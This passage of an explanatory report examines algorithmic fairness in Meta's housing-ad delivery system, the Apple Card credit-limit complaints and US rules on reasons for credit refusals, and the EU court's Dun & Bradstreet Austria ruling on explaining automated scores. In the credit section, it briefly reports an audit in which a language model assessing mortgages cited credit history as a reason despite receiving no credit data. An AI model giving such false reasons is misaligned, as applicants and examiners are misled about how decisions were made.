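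A running-shoe advertiser arguably pays to have its ad shown to likely clickers. Showing housing ads this way is harder to justify, because the people left out lose a chance to apply. The clicks the model learned from may also reflect which homes people were shown in the past.

### The settlement of June 2022

The US housing department filed a complaint against Meta in August 2018, and the Justice Department sued on 21 June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids housing discrimination by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, this was the first federal lawsuit to challenge algorithmic bias under the Act. The suit challenged three practices: letting advertisers target people by protected characteristics, offering a tool that found people who resembled an advertiser's existing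 audience, and using delivery algorithms that relied partly on protected characteristics.

Meta and the U.S. Department of Justice had already negotiated the *Settlement Agreement* (2022), which the court approved within a week. Meta denied wrongdoing. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act but trivial for a company of its size, and agreed to stop offering the lookalike tool for housing ads. More importantly, it promised to build what became the Variance Reduction System, under court supervision until June 2026.

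The settlement left the numerical targets for later. If the two sides had not agreed on them, the settlement would have lapsed and the government could have resumed its case.

### How the system worked

Meta (2023) acknowledged that people's interests and activity could affect how ads reach different groups even when advertisers can't target by demographics. It said the new system would help make the audience that saw an ad more like the audience that was eligible to see it. The process had six steps:

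1. The advertiser declares that an ad is about housing. Meta also checks for housing ads itself and refuses to run them without this label.
2. Meta measures the eligible audience, which means everyone who fits the advertiser's choices and has seen at least one ad of any kind in the past 30 days. Each person counts in proportion to the number of ads they saw, so someone who saw 200 counts ten times as much as someone who saw 20. Meta uses a sample, normally of about 6,000 people.
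3. Once the ad is running, Meta counts its impressions, the number of times it appears on a screen, by the viewers' sex and estimated race. Sex comes from users' profiles.
4. Meta adds noise to the counts to hide any individual's estimated race, using differential privacy as Apple does for its phone statistics.
5. A model raises or lowers the bid for each potential viewer to bring the actual audience closer to the eligible one. The model does not receive that person's sex or race. It works from a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest measured imbalance, and has learned from past data which adjustments tend to help.
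6. Meta repeats the measurement and the adjustment as the ad continues to run.

In the earlier example, raising the bid for women to $2.60 would lift the ad's value to 6.2 cents, and women would start to see it. Lowering the bid for men to $1.60 would cut its value to 5.8 cents, and men would stop seeing it. Either change would reduce the imbalance if applied to some of the auctions, but only the first would show the ad to anyone new.

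Meta does not keep records of users' race, so it estimates race using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The method starts with census figures on the race of people with a given surname, then adjusts them for the racial makeup of the person's ZIP code. Suppose 60% of people with a surname are White, 35% are Black and 5% belong to other groups. Someone with that surname lives in a ZIP code with 0.6 times the national share of White residents, three times the national share of Black residents and the usual share of everyone else. Multiplying each percentage by the matching ratio gives 36, 105 and 5. Rescaling these to add up to 100% gives a 72% chance that the person is Black and a 25% chance that they are White. Meta assigns a race when one group's probability passes 50%, and otherwise treats the person's race as unknown.

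### Targets and results

The settlement's measure of imbalance is called variance, although it differs from the variance used in statistics. It is half the sum, over all groups, of the difference between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the ad's impressions:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|.

If the eligible audience is 50% men and 50% women, and 60% of impressions go to men and 40% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10), or 10%. To match the eligible audience, 10% of impressions would have to move from men to women. Meta calculates the variance for race the same way, using four groups: Black, Hispanic, White and other.

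The measure understates skews that affect small groups. If 12% of the eligible audience is Black but Black users get 2% of the impressions, the variance can still be 10%, even though they have lost five-sixths of their share. Even the 60/40 ad has a selection ratio of 0.67, which would fail the four-fifths rule.

In January 2023, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) told the court the targets it had agreed with Meta. Each target sets a minimum coverage, which is the percentage of housing ads with a variance of no more than 10% or 5%. The table gives the targets and results for ads with more than 1,000 impressions.

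| Variance | Target for April 2023 | Result, January–April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, up to 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, up to 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, up to 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, up to 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The results come from the first and fifth reports by the consulting firm Guidehouse, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). Meta proposed Guidehouse as independent reviewer, with the Justice Department's consent, and pays the firm. Guidehouse also verified compliance in its second, third and fourth reports. Meta met separate, slightly lower targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions. By late summer 2024, about one in seven larger ads still had a variance above 10% by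 estimated race.

Some ads will miss the target by chance. If each impression were equally likely to go to a man or a woman, an ad with 300 impressions would still deviate from an even split by more than 5 percentage points about 8% of the time. With 1,000 impressions, this would almost never happen.

Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) called the first verification "another step to help advance fairness and equity" in its ads. Guidehouse's coverage figures matched Meta's exactly, but the firm had applied an agreed formula to totals that Meta supplied, so the match is weaker evidence than it might seem. Guidehouse also tested parts of Meta's method on invented data, but Imana and colleagues point out that it ran no test ads, had no access to Meta's internal data and received no information about costs.

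Coverage also counts every ad equally, however many people it reaches. Meta could in principle meet the targets with small ads and leave the largest ones skewed. Imana and colleagues illustrated this with a hypothetical case based on 32,867 political ads, whose sizes Meta publishes. Leaving out the largest 19% of them, as the final race target would allow, would exempt 78.9% of all impressions. Guidehouse's figures are mild evidence against this happening, since ads with more than 1,000 impressions met the thresholds slightly more often than the full set did. But that category includes every ad above 1,000 impressions, so we can tell little from it about ads with a million.

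### Fewer people at a higher cost

Another gap in the settlement is that it counts impressions instead of people. If the eligible audience is evenly split between men and women, an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times has zero variance. Imana and colleagues therefore tested how many people the ads reached, using only the tools available to an ordinary advertiser.

They ran each ad twice, once declared as housing and once undeclared. Running undeclared housing ads would have broken Meta's rules, so they used six other ads: a hair product associated with Black women, golf, two universities, an insurance product and a financial product. They tested each ad for both sex and race on three audiences, which made 36 pairs. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions.

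The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, which include race. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of viewers, but it reports their broad region. The researchers listed only Black voters in some regions and only White voters in the others, so the region revealed the viewer's race. They skipped the usual check of swapping the regions, to save money and because earlier work had found swapping made little difference.

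The system did reduce variance. By race, all 18 undeclared ads had variance above 10%, while all 18 declared ads were below 10% and 15 of them were below 5%. By sex, 15 of 18 ads were already below 5% without the system. If housing ads behave similarly, much of Meta's high coverage by sex would have existed anyway.

Meta does not disclose the eligible audience, so the researchers had to estimate it from the average delivery of the declared ads. This is partly circular, since ads will tend to be close to their own average. However, that average was 42% Black and 58% White, close to the 43% and 57% given by a separate estimate based on how many people on each list had Meta accounts.

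Balancing delivery meant that declared ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average and that reaching 1,000 people cost 12.0% more. Because the budgets were equal, these figures largely describe the same result.

Imana and colleagues found that, in four of six comparisons, the hair product ad reached fewer people in both groups when the system was on. In a fifth, one group lost a lot of exposure without a matching gain for the other. The researchers call this levelling down, and it resembles lowering the bid for men in the earlier example. The better balance in these tests came mainly from showing the ad to fewer people, which the settlement does not forbid.

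This may not fully apply to housing. The hair product naturally reached more Black users and more women, so the system cut delivery to groups that a housing campaign would often want to protect. An ad that skewed towards White users should be corrected in the other direction. The tests were also short, and the system took a few hours to take effect, so a campaign lasting weeks might give a different result.

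The extra cost seems avoidable. The researchers also split a $20 budget into four separate $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, this reached more people in each group than a single campaign under Meta's system. But to do this for advertisers, Meta would have to sort individual users by estimated race. Under the settlement, it proposed to use these estimates only to measure whole groups, so this remedy could raise new privacy and legal objections.

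Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it appeared to reduce bias much less. The hair-product ad went to Black users 60–65% of the time when undeclared, 43–44% when declared as housing, and 55–60% when declared as a job or credit ad. Its variance stayed above 10% when declared as a job or credit ad. The test covered only one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that Meta applied a looser standard to ads for which no court required a strict one.

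In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a summary of the study for the campaign group Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) adds that the system does not cover disability, national origin or combinations of characteristics. For example, an ad shown only to equal numbers of Black women and White men could be balanced by sex and by race even though no Black man saw it.

### How errors in estimated race affect the result

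Mistakes in estimating race tend to make delivery look more balanced than it is. If an audience is half Black and half White, and 60% of an ad's impressions go to White users, the true variance is 10%. A method that assigns 20% of each group to the other will count 56% of the impressions as White (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%). The eligible audience will still appear evenly split, so the measured variance will be only 6%. With the same error rate, an ad with a true variance of 16% would have a measured variance of 9.6% and pass the 10% threshold. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) found that errors in inferred race can also hide a real skew in outside audits, and they propose a correction.

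Real errors are unlikely to be spread this evenly. The system will probably classify a Black user with a common surname in a mostly White ZIP code as White, so it could miss a skew that mainly affects such users.

The privacy noise probably made the targets harder to meet, while wrong race estimates made them easier, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out. In Guidehouse's invented data, the average variance was 5.0% without noise and 6.7% with it, and the share of ads within the 10% threshold fell from 96.0% to 85.3%. Meta argued that noise should not, on average, increase coverage. Guidehouse later identified exceptions, including when many ads have few impressions, but did not think they affected its verification.

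The 50% probability threshold matters even more. When Guidehouse raised it to 60% in the same data, without noise, the average variance rose from 5.0% to 9.3%, and coverage at the 10% threshold fell from 96.0% to 59.5%. A higher threshold makes the remaining estimates more reliable but leaves more people out, so the 60% result is not necessarily closer to the truth. Guidehouse considered 50% reasonable because it is common practice. Invented data can't show how much Meta's real results would change, but this sensitivity is a good reason to publish results at several thresholds.

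The outside study offers some reassurance because it took race from voter records rather than inferring it from surnames. It found that Meta's system, which adjusts ad delivery using estimated race, also reduced the skew by recorded race, at least between Black and White users in one state.

### After June 2026

The settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026, and it is unclear whether Meta still runs the system. As of November 2025, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed no entries in the court record after January 2023, when the two sides agreed on the targets. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced an extension or a replacement.

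The court's order bound Meta only during the term, so without an extension the company no longer has to meet the targets or pay for a reviewer. Meta may still have a legal reason to keep the system, because the Fair Housing Act still applies and the government's promise not to sue over the same practices lasted only as long as the settlement. However, the department's 2026 opinion against disparate-impact guidelines for hiring suggests that it might not bring such a case.

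The order never applied outside the United States. In *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 interview by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, the lawyer Berty Bannor said the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had found that Meta discriminated by sex in choosing who saw its job ads. Bannor's Dutch women's rights organisation had brought a case against Meta over the ads.

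Outsiders could repeat the paired tests to check whether Meta still corrects bias in the audiences for American housing ads. The 36 original pairs of ads had a combined budget of $1,440. If declaring an ad as housing no longer made its audience more balanced, Meta would probably have switched off or weakened the system.

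## Apple Card and the reasons given for a credit refusal

Auditors could measure the skew in Meta's ads without knowing why any one person missed an ad, but someone who is refused credit, or offered far less than expected, usually wants to know why. In November 2019, customers of Apple Card, a credit card Apple had launched that August, complained that nobody could tell them. New York's financial regulator later found no unlawful discrimination. The bank behind the card could in fact explain its decisions, but it had not explained them to its customers.

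### The complaints and the investigation

Goldman Sachs, which issued the Apple Card, decided who got one and how much they could borrow. On 7 November David Heinemeier Hansson, a software developer, began tweeting that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's. Wieczner and Morris (2019) put her limit at $57.24. According to Engadget's *New York investigates claims of sexism in Apple Card credit limits (updated)* (2019), she had the higher credit score, and customer service did little beyond mentioning a "formal internal complaint". Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak then tweeted that his limit was ten times his wife's, although they had no separate accounts or assets.

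Goldman Sachs reviewed both couples' files again and within days raised the women's limits to match their husbands'. Few customers could have got such a quick review, because the bank then made new cardholders wait six months before they could appeal. It dropped that rule after the publicity.

For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and analysed the bank's decisions on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It used regression, a statistical method that can estimate whether sex still makes a difference after accounting for other recorded differences between applicants. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The department found no evidence of disparate treatment (deliberately judging people by different standards) and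 no violation through disparate impact (a policy that looks neutral but produces unequal outcomes).

Many of the couples believed that spouses who share their finances should get the same terms. But a bank scores each person's credit record, and the spouses' records differed. In some couples, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one spouse had several credit cards and the other had a single card.

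Because it covered so many applicants, the analysis is good evidence against a large gap between similar men and women. It is harder to say how small a gap it rules out, because the department published no estimates and did not explain how it identified applicants' sex. The comparison also misses some of what people consider unfair. A woman whose husband alone signed the mortgage has a thinner credit record, and a regression compares her with men whose records are equally thin, so it could show no gap even if far more women than men were in that position. The department acknowledged that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate past inequality.

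### A lawful decision without an explanation

When the department asked about the people who had complained to it, Goldman Sachs identified the factors behind every decision, such as income, debts and missed payments. The bank could therefore explain the decisions of a model that Hansson had suggested was a "black box". Customers did not get the same information, partly because the law did not require it. According to the department, US lenders must explain a refusal but not the size of a credit limit, so a customer who received a $57 limit was not entitled to reasons.

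*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) notes that the duty to give reasons also covers some refusals to increase existing credit. The Washington Post's *Apple Card algorithm sparks gender bias allegations against Goldman Sachs* (2019) reported that the bank had denied Hansson's wife an increase. She may therefore have had a right to reasons for that refusal but not for her original credit limit.

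The department criticised Goldman Sachs for rushing out the card without preparing for results that would surprise people. It said the decisions appeared consistent with the bank's credit policy, but not how the bank had worked out which factors mattered in each case. This consistency makes the bank's reasons plausible but doesn't show that they were faithful to how it made the decisions.

### What US law requires

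Since 1976 the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, administered by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). A lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

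The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. It must disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. A notice may say "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The comment sets no fixed number of reasons, though the agency thinks more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

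Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, and it wanted these notices to help applicants improve their finances or correct mistakes. The New York department cites a 2013 federal study in which 5% of consumers had errors in their credit reports serious enough to raise their borrowing costs.

In May 2022, the CFPB stated in a circular that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, even when they use complex algorithms they don't fully understand. A second circular on complex models, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), warned lenders against ticking the nearest item on the agency's sample form. If a model refused someone because of their profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough.

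The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency's statement that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final". Lenders' duties did not change, because the circulars were policy statements that interpreted existing law. The warning about the nearest item, for example, came from the official commentary on Regulation B, which still applies. The withdrawal did remove some useful examples for lenders and a sign to applicants that the agency intended to enforce the rule when lenders use complex models.

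A change to the discrimination rules matters more. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B (*12 CFR Part 1002*), which now states that ECOA does not provide for disparate-impact liability. The amended regulation took effect on 21 July. Under the old test, a lender could break the law unintentionally if its policy had a discriminatory effect that it could not justify. NCLC, a consumer-law group, traces the test to 1977.

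Two lawsuits challenge the change. Housing groups and two companies filed the first in Washington in May, but they did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. Written arguments in that case are due to continue until 12 January 2027, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed the second on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Unless a court sets the rule aside, federal examiners who apply Regulation B will look for only one of the two kinds of discrimination that New York looked for at Goldman Sachs. State laws, including New York's ban on sex discrimination in credit, are separate from the federal rule.

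### How lenders compute the reasons

The reasons for a refusal are easy to calculate if the lender uses a scorecard, which gives points for each factor and adds them up. The official interpretation describes two acceptable methods. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The table shows an invented applicant who scored 45 when the pass mark was 68. Utilisation is the share of available credit that a person is using.

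| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Utilisation | 15 | 28 | 29 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 12 | 20 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is 13 points for utilisation when compared with people who just passed, but 20 points for payment history when compared with everyone. The lender could therefore lawfully list either factor first.

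Many lenders now use models whose scores cannot be split into points so easily. A common type, gradient-boosted trees, adds up the results of many small decision trees. In such a model, high utilisation might add little to the predicted risk for someone who has always paid on time but a lot for someone who hasn't, so utilisation has no fixed number of points.

Shapley values are a way to divide up the result anyway. The method starts with a comparison applicant whom the lender would approve and replaces that person's details with the refused applicant's, one factor at a time, recording how much the prediction changes at each step. Because the size of a step can depend on which factors came before it, the method repeats this for every possible order:

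Shapley value of a factor = average, over all orders, of (prediction after adding the factor − prediction before adding it).

Suppose a model gives the comparison applicant a 10% chance of default. High utilisation alone adds 4 percentage points and missed payments alone add 6, but the two together add 16. A short credit history always adds 2. The refused applicant has all three, so the model predicts a 28% chance of default. The lender refuses anyone above 20%.

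| Order of adding | Utilisation | Missed payments | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation, payments, history | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| Utilisation, history, payments | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| Payments, utilisation, history | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Payments, history, utilisation | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| History, utilisation, payments | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| History, payments, utilisation | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **7** | **9** | **2** |

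The three values add up to 18 percentage points, the full difference between 10% and 28%. Utilisation and missed payments cause an extra 6 points in combination, which the method splits equally between them. A notice based on these values would list missed payments first.

Researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed using Shapley values for refusal notices, and the bank later applied for a patent on the procedure. As Shanklin and colleagues describe it, the procedure groups related data into factors an applicant would understand, then names the factors with the largest values. Grouping also keeps the calculation manageable. For each comparison applicant, three factors require predictions for eight combinations, six require 64, and 30 would require more than a billion.

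Shapley values are numbers, so someone still has to put them into words. In an example from *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), a chatbot wrote a refusal letter telling the applicant that the requested loan ran for 48 months, while loans to approved applicants averaged about 18.

### Saying what would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. In the example above, lowering utilisation to the comparison applicant's level would cut the predicted risk to 18%, and the lender would approve the loan. A clean payment record would cut it to 16%. A longer credit history would cut it only to 26%, which is still too high for approval.

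A counterfactual explanation is often more useful to the applicant than a Shapley value. Missed payments had the larger value, but nobody can undo them, whereas many people can pay down a card. Several counterfactuals can be correct for the same facts, so the lender has to choose which to give. Sometimes no single change is enough. If a model applies one penalty to anybody with either of two faults, an applicant with both must fix both to remove it, and a method that tests one change at a time will not identify either.

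In June 2020, Apple and Goldman Sachs introduced a similar program, Path to Apple Card, which gave some refused applicants step-by-step instructions, such as paying on time and reducing card debt, and promised approval to those who completed them satisfactorily. By the time of the New York department's report in March 2021, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had received a card. The first participants were only then finishing, so these figures don't give a success rate. They suggest that refused applicants want this kind of advice, but they are weaker evidence that the steps matched the reasons for each refusal, since paying on time and owing less would improve almost anyone's application.

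### Why the reasons can differ for the same decision

The choice of comparison group affects Shapley values as much as it affects a scorecard. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records and examined a refused applicant who had a recent serious delinquency (a long-overdue payment) and was using 53% of their available credit. When they compared the applicant with a broad sample of people who had just passed, the delinquency contributed most to the applicant's worse score. They then kept the applicant and model the same but used a comparison group of people who had just passed and had payment histories more like the applicant's. This group used 27% of their available credit on average, and the applicant's credit use became the leading factor.

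This is one case from simulated data, so it shows that the leading reason can change but not how often. Either comparison seems reasonable, since both use people who narrowly passed. Shanklin and colleagues also favour a comparison close to the pass mark, because it shows where the applicant fell short of the standard for approval. Wells Fargo's procedure permits such a comparison, but the researchers' illustration used a much stronger applicant, with favourable values at the 75th percentile of every factor.

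A refusal notice can also leave out the most useful correction when risk factors interact. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high utilisation add 4 points of risk, but only when both are present. (The points are log-odds, which credit models often use to measure risk.) Overdue payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the record. The Shapley method splits the 4 points equally between credit history and utilisation, so a notice with two reasons would name overdue payments and enquiries. Yet correcting utilisation alone would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the utilisation figure were a mistake in the credit report, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

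A notice that lists four reasons would avoid the problem here because it would name every factor. Real models usually have more than four factors, so what applicants learn still depends on the order in which the factors are ranked.

Tests of whether an explanation is faithful can also give conflicting results. The comprehensiveness test removes the stated reason and measures how far the score falls. The sufficiency test keeps only the stated reason and measures how much of the score remains. In the example, removing utilisation lowers the risk by 4 points and removing overdue payments lowers it by 3, so utilisation ranks higher on comprehensiveness. But utilisation alone adds nothing, while overdue payments alone add 3 points, so overdue payments rank higher on sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests can conflict with each other and with a third, which checks how well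 an explanation predicts the effect of changing the inputs.

They conclude that no test is correct for every purpose, and that a lender should justify its choice by the notice's purpose. This seems right, but the two purposes of a refusal notice can favour different tests. An applicant who wants to qualify next time needs to know which change would help most, while an investigator looking for discrimination needs to know everything that influenced the score, including things the applicant can't change.

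Overlapping data makes the ranking even less reliable. Suppose a model receives two copies of the same record of a missed payment. Removing either copy changes nothing because the other remains, so testing them one at a time makes both look irrelevant. The Shapley method can attribute half of the record's effect to each copy. A lender can avoid this by treating overlapping data as one factor, as Sudjianto and Burakov do with a card's balance, limit and utilisation. But then the notice may be vague, because the applicant can't tell from a high value for the group whether the balance was too high or the limit too low.

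Factors that are closely related but aren't copies are harder to handle. Suppose a model scores only utilisation, and people with high utilisation also tend to make many credit enquiries. Some versions of the Shapley method fill in missing details with values typical of similar people, so they will attribute part of the score to enquiries, because enquiries help to predict utilisation. A notice that listed enquiries would then name a factor the model never scored, which the official interpretation forbids. Other versions avoid this mistake by filling in each detail separately, but they test the model on combinations that may not exist, such as a large balance on a card with a tiny limit.

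### How a lender could hide a factor

A dishonest lender could use the same choices to keep an embarrassing factor off the notice, most simply by choosing comparison applicants who share it. If a model penalises people for living in a certain area and every comparison applicant lives there too, the area's Shapley value will be zero.

A lender could also keep a factor off the notice by splitting it. Suppose missed payments add 9 points regardless of what else is in the record, and the lender divides them among three data fields with equal effects. Each field then gets a value of 3, so any four other factors worth more than 3 points each will appear on the notice instead.

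In a more elaborate method, the lender could add a program that recognises the unrealistic combinations and sends them to a harmless second model, while the discriminatory model still assesses real applicants. The Shapley calculation would then mostly describe the harmless model.

All of these would break the rule that reasons must be accurate, but an applicant who sees only one notice could not detect them. False reasons can also arise without intent to deceive. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) audited language models that assess mortgage applications. One model, adapted for finance, received no information about anyone's credit, yet it gave credit history as a reason in 52.6% of Georgia cases from Black neighbourhoods and 45.9% of those from White ones.

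An examiner therefore shouldn't rely on a lender's explanations to detect discrimination. New York's regression was a better check because it compared decisions with applicants' records, regardless of the reasons the bank gave. An examiner with access to the model could also change one factor in real applications and see which decisions change. The end of the federal effects test makes such checks less likely, because lenders have less reason to look for unequal outcomes that Regulation B no longer forbids.

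### Models simple enough to read

A lender could avoid much of this by using a model that people can read directly, such as a scorecard. A scorecard adds up points for each factor, so nobody has to estimate afterwards how much each one contributed. An examiner can check the total by hand, and a lender can't hide a second model inside the scorecard.

The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate, and Sudjianto and Burakov explain one reason why. A conventional scorecard gives 85% utilisation the same value for someone with a 15-year record and no late payments as for someone with a two-year record and recent ones. Gradient-boosted trees can treat the two cases differently. In the simulated data, higher utilisation always increased the risk for people with long credit histories, but for some people with histories shorter than about 39 months, it reduced the risk when utilisation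 was low. The values that scorecards use often missed this effect. Because the researchers built the effect into the data, the simulation can't show how much accuracy a real lender would lose. A lender that found such a pattern could give short histories their own utilisation points and still have a readable scorecard.

Each lender can estimate the loss of accuracy by running both models on the same past applicants. For example, if 3.0% of 8,000 borrowers chosen by the complex model defaulted, compared with 3.2% of the same number chosen by the scorecard, the scorecard would cause 16 extra defaults. At an average loss of $5,000 per default, that would cost $10 per loan. Some lenders, but not all, would accept this cost in return for reasons that are easy to check.

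As with error rates, the estimate would be uncertain because the outcomes of refused applicants are missing. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, an earlier lending policy approved 69% of applicants, and 3.3% of those defaulted. The default rate for all applicants was 8.7%, which implies a rate of about 21% among those the policy refused. A test on past borrowers would provide little information about that riskier group, where the two models might differ most.

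After launching Apple Card, Goldman Sachs offered some applicants with little or no credit history a second chance if they let it use their record of buying Apple devices. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services, the bank ended the programme after concluding that the data did not make its decisions more accurate. The department did not publish the results.

Lenders that use scorecards still have to choose how to work out the reasons for a refusal. The invented applicant's score of 45 points was easy to read, but the first reason on the notice depended on whether the lender compared them with people who had just passed or with everyone. The CFPB could settle this by requiring the comparison with people who had just passed, which shows applicants where they fell short of approval. It could also require lenders to name the comparison group on the notice, whether they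 use scorecards or complex models.

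## The European right to an explanation: the Dun and Bradstreet Austria case

American lenders must list the main reasons for a refusal but need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant. People in the European Union can ask for more when a computer makes the decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant explaining one person's result or only describing the system in general. The EU's highest court ruled on this on 27 February 2025, in a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract.

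### The refusal

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a customer identified only as CK. An Austrian mobile operator refused her a contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrets protected everything it had not already told her. It lost in October 2019 but still gave her no more information, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, found that she had already received enough.

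The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, although the operator had refused her as too great a risk for payments of €10 a month. The Vienna court that heard her next challenge saw clear signs that this information was false.

That court appointed an expert, who listed what CK needed: her own data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The company would also have to supply the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The Vienna court then asked the EU court whether the GDPR required all this.

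### When a score counts as a decision

The right covers decisions made entirely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. The EU court had ruled in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. In such cases, a scoring company cannot avoid the right by arguing that the operator or the bank refused the customer. Without this rule, the agency would owe the customer no explanation, and the bank could not explain the score because it had not calculated it.

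This test depends on what the recipient does with the score. The score is effectively the decision if an operator's software refuses everyone below 50, but probably not if a bank employee reads it alongside payslips and often overrules it. An employee who follows 98 of every 100 low scores is closer to the first case, but a customer can't see that percentage and so may not know whether the right applies.

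### What the company must explain

The EU court held that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. A general brochure about credit scoring would therefore not be enough, nor would an accurate account of a different calculation. If the Vienna court confirms that the real assessment differed from the score CK received, Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached the real assessment.

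The company also has to make its explanation concise and intelligible, however complex the model is. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because the explanation is meant to let the person contest the decision. A formula with 40 coefficients could be accurate and still leave CK unable to see that an old address had counted against her.

The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that the Vienna judges could accept a counterfactual explanation of how far different data would have changed CK's result. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how it used them. An American notice that listed only "length of residence" would probably not meet this requirement.

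The expert's list would have let a specialist recalculate CK's score. The EU court's standard is better for an ordinary reader, but it leaves that reader dependent on an authority or a court to check whether the explanation is true.

### How to weigh a trade secret

EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can easily qualify. Austrian law also generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business secret.

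The EU court ruled out such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the year of scores on the expert's list. Antunes (2025) concludes in *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* that laws that automatically shield trade secrets from disclosure need revision.

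This is a sensible compromise, because a customer usually needs much less detail than a competitor would want. An agency might have good grounds to withhold the exact points for every factor, but hardly any for hiding that one unpaid bill caused the refusal. The compromise depends on authorities having staff who can read a scoring model. It is also slow, and most people who want a phone will have found another operator before the authority decides.

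### Two letters about the same refusal

Suppose a phone company automatically refuses a 23-year-old applicant, and she asks the scoring agency why. The agency might reply:

> The phone company refused your application because your credit score was too low. We calculate scores with a recognised statistical method that gives equal weight to several personal and economic characteristics. We cannot provide further details because the method is a trade secret.

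This letter would probably not satisfy the right to an explanation, and attaching the formula would not change that. The applicant can't tell which of her data the agency used, so she can't correct a mistake or argue that a factor is unfair. The agency also decided that its secret outweighed her right, but that decision now belongs to an authority or a court.

A better reply might be:

> Your score was 44 out of 100, and the phone company automatically refuses applicants below 50. We used four facts: your age, your two changes of address since 2024, an €80 bill that a shop sent to debt collectors in March 2026, and your lack of any earlier phone contract. The bill lowered your score by 12 points. Without it you would have scored 56, and the company would have accepted you. The changes of address lowered your score by 4 points and the other two facts by 1 point each, so none of these alone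 changed the result. If any of this is wrong, you can write to us and a member of staff will review your score.

This letter might pass, because it names the data, describes their effect and identifies the change that would have reversed the decision. The applicant might know at once that she had paid the bill or that it belonged to a previous tenant. However, the agency could write it only if the phone company had disclosed its cut-off of 50. The agency might also object that a competitor could reconstruct the whole scorecard from enough such letters. It could address this by omitting the points but keeping the sentence about what would have happened without the bill.

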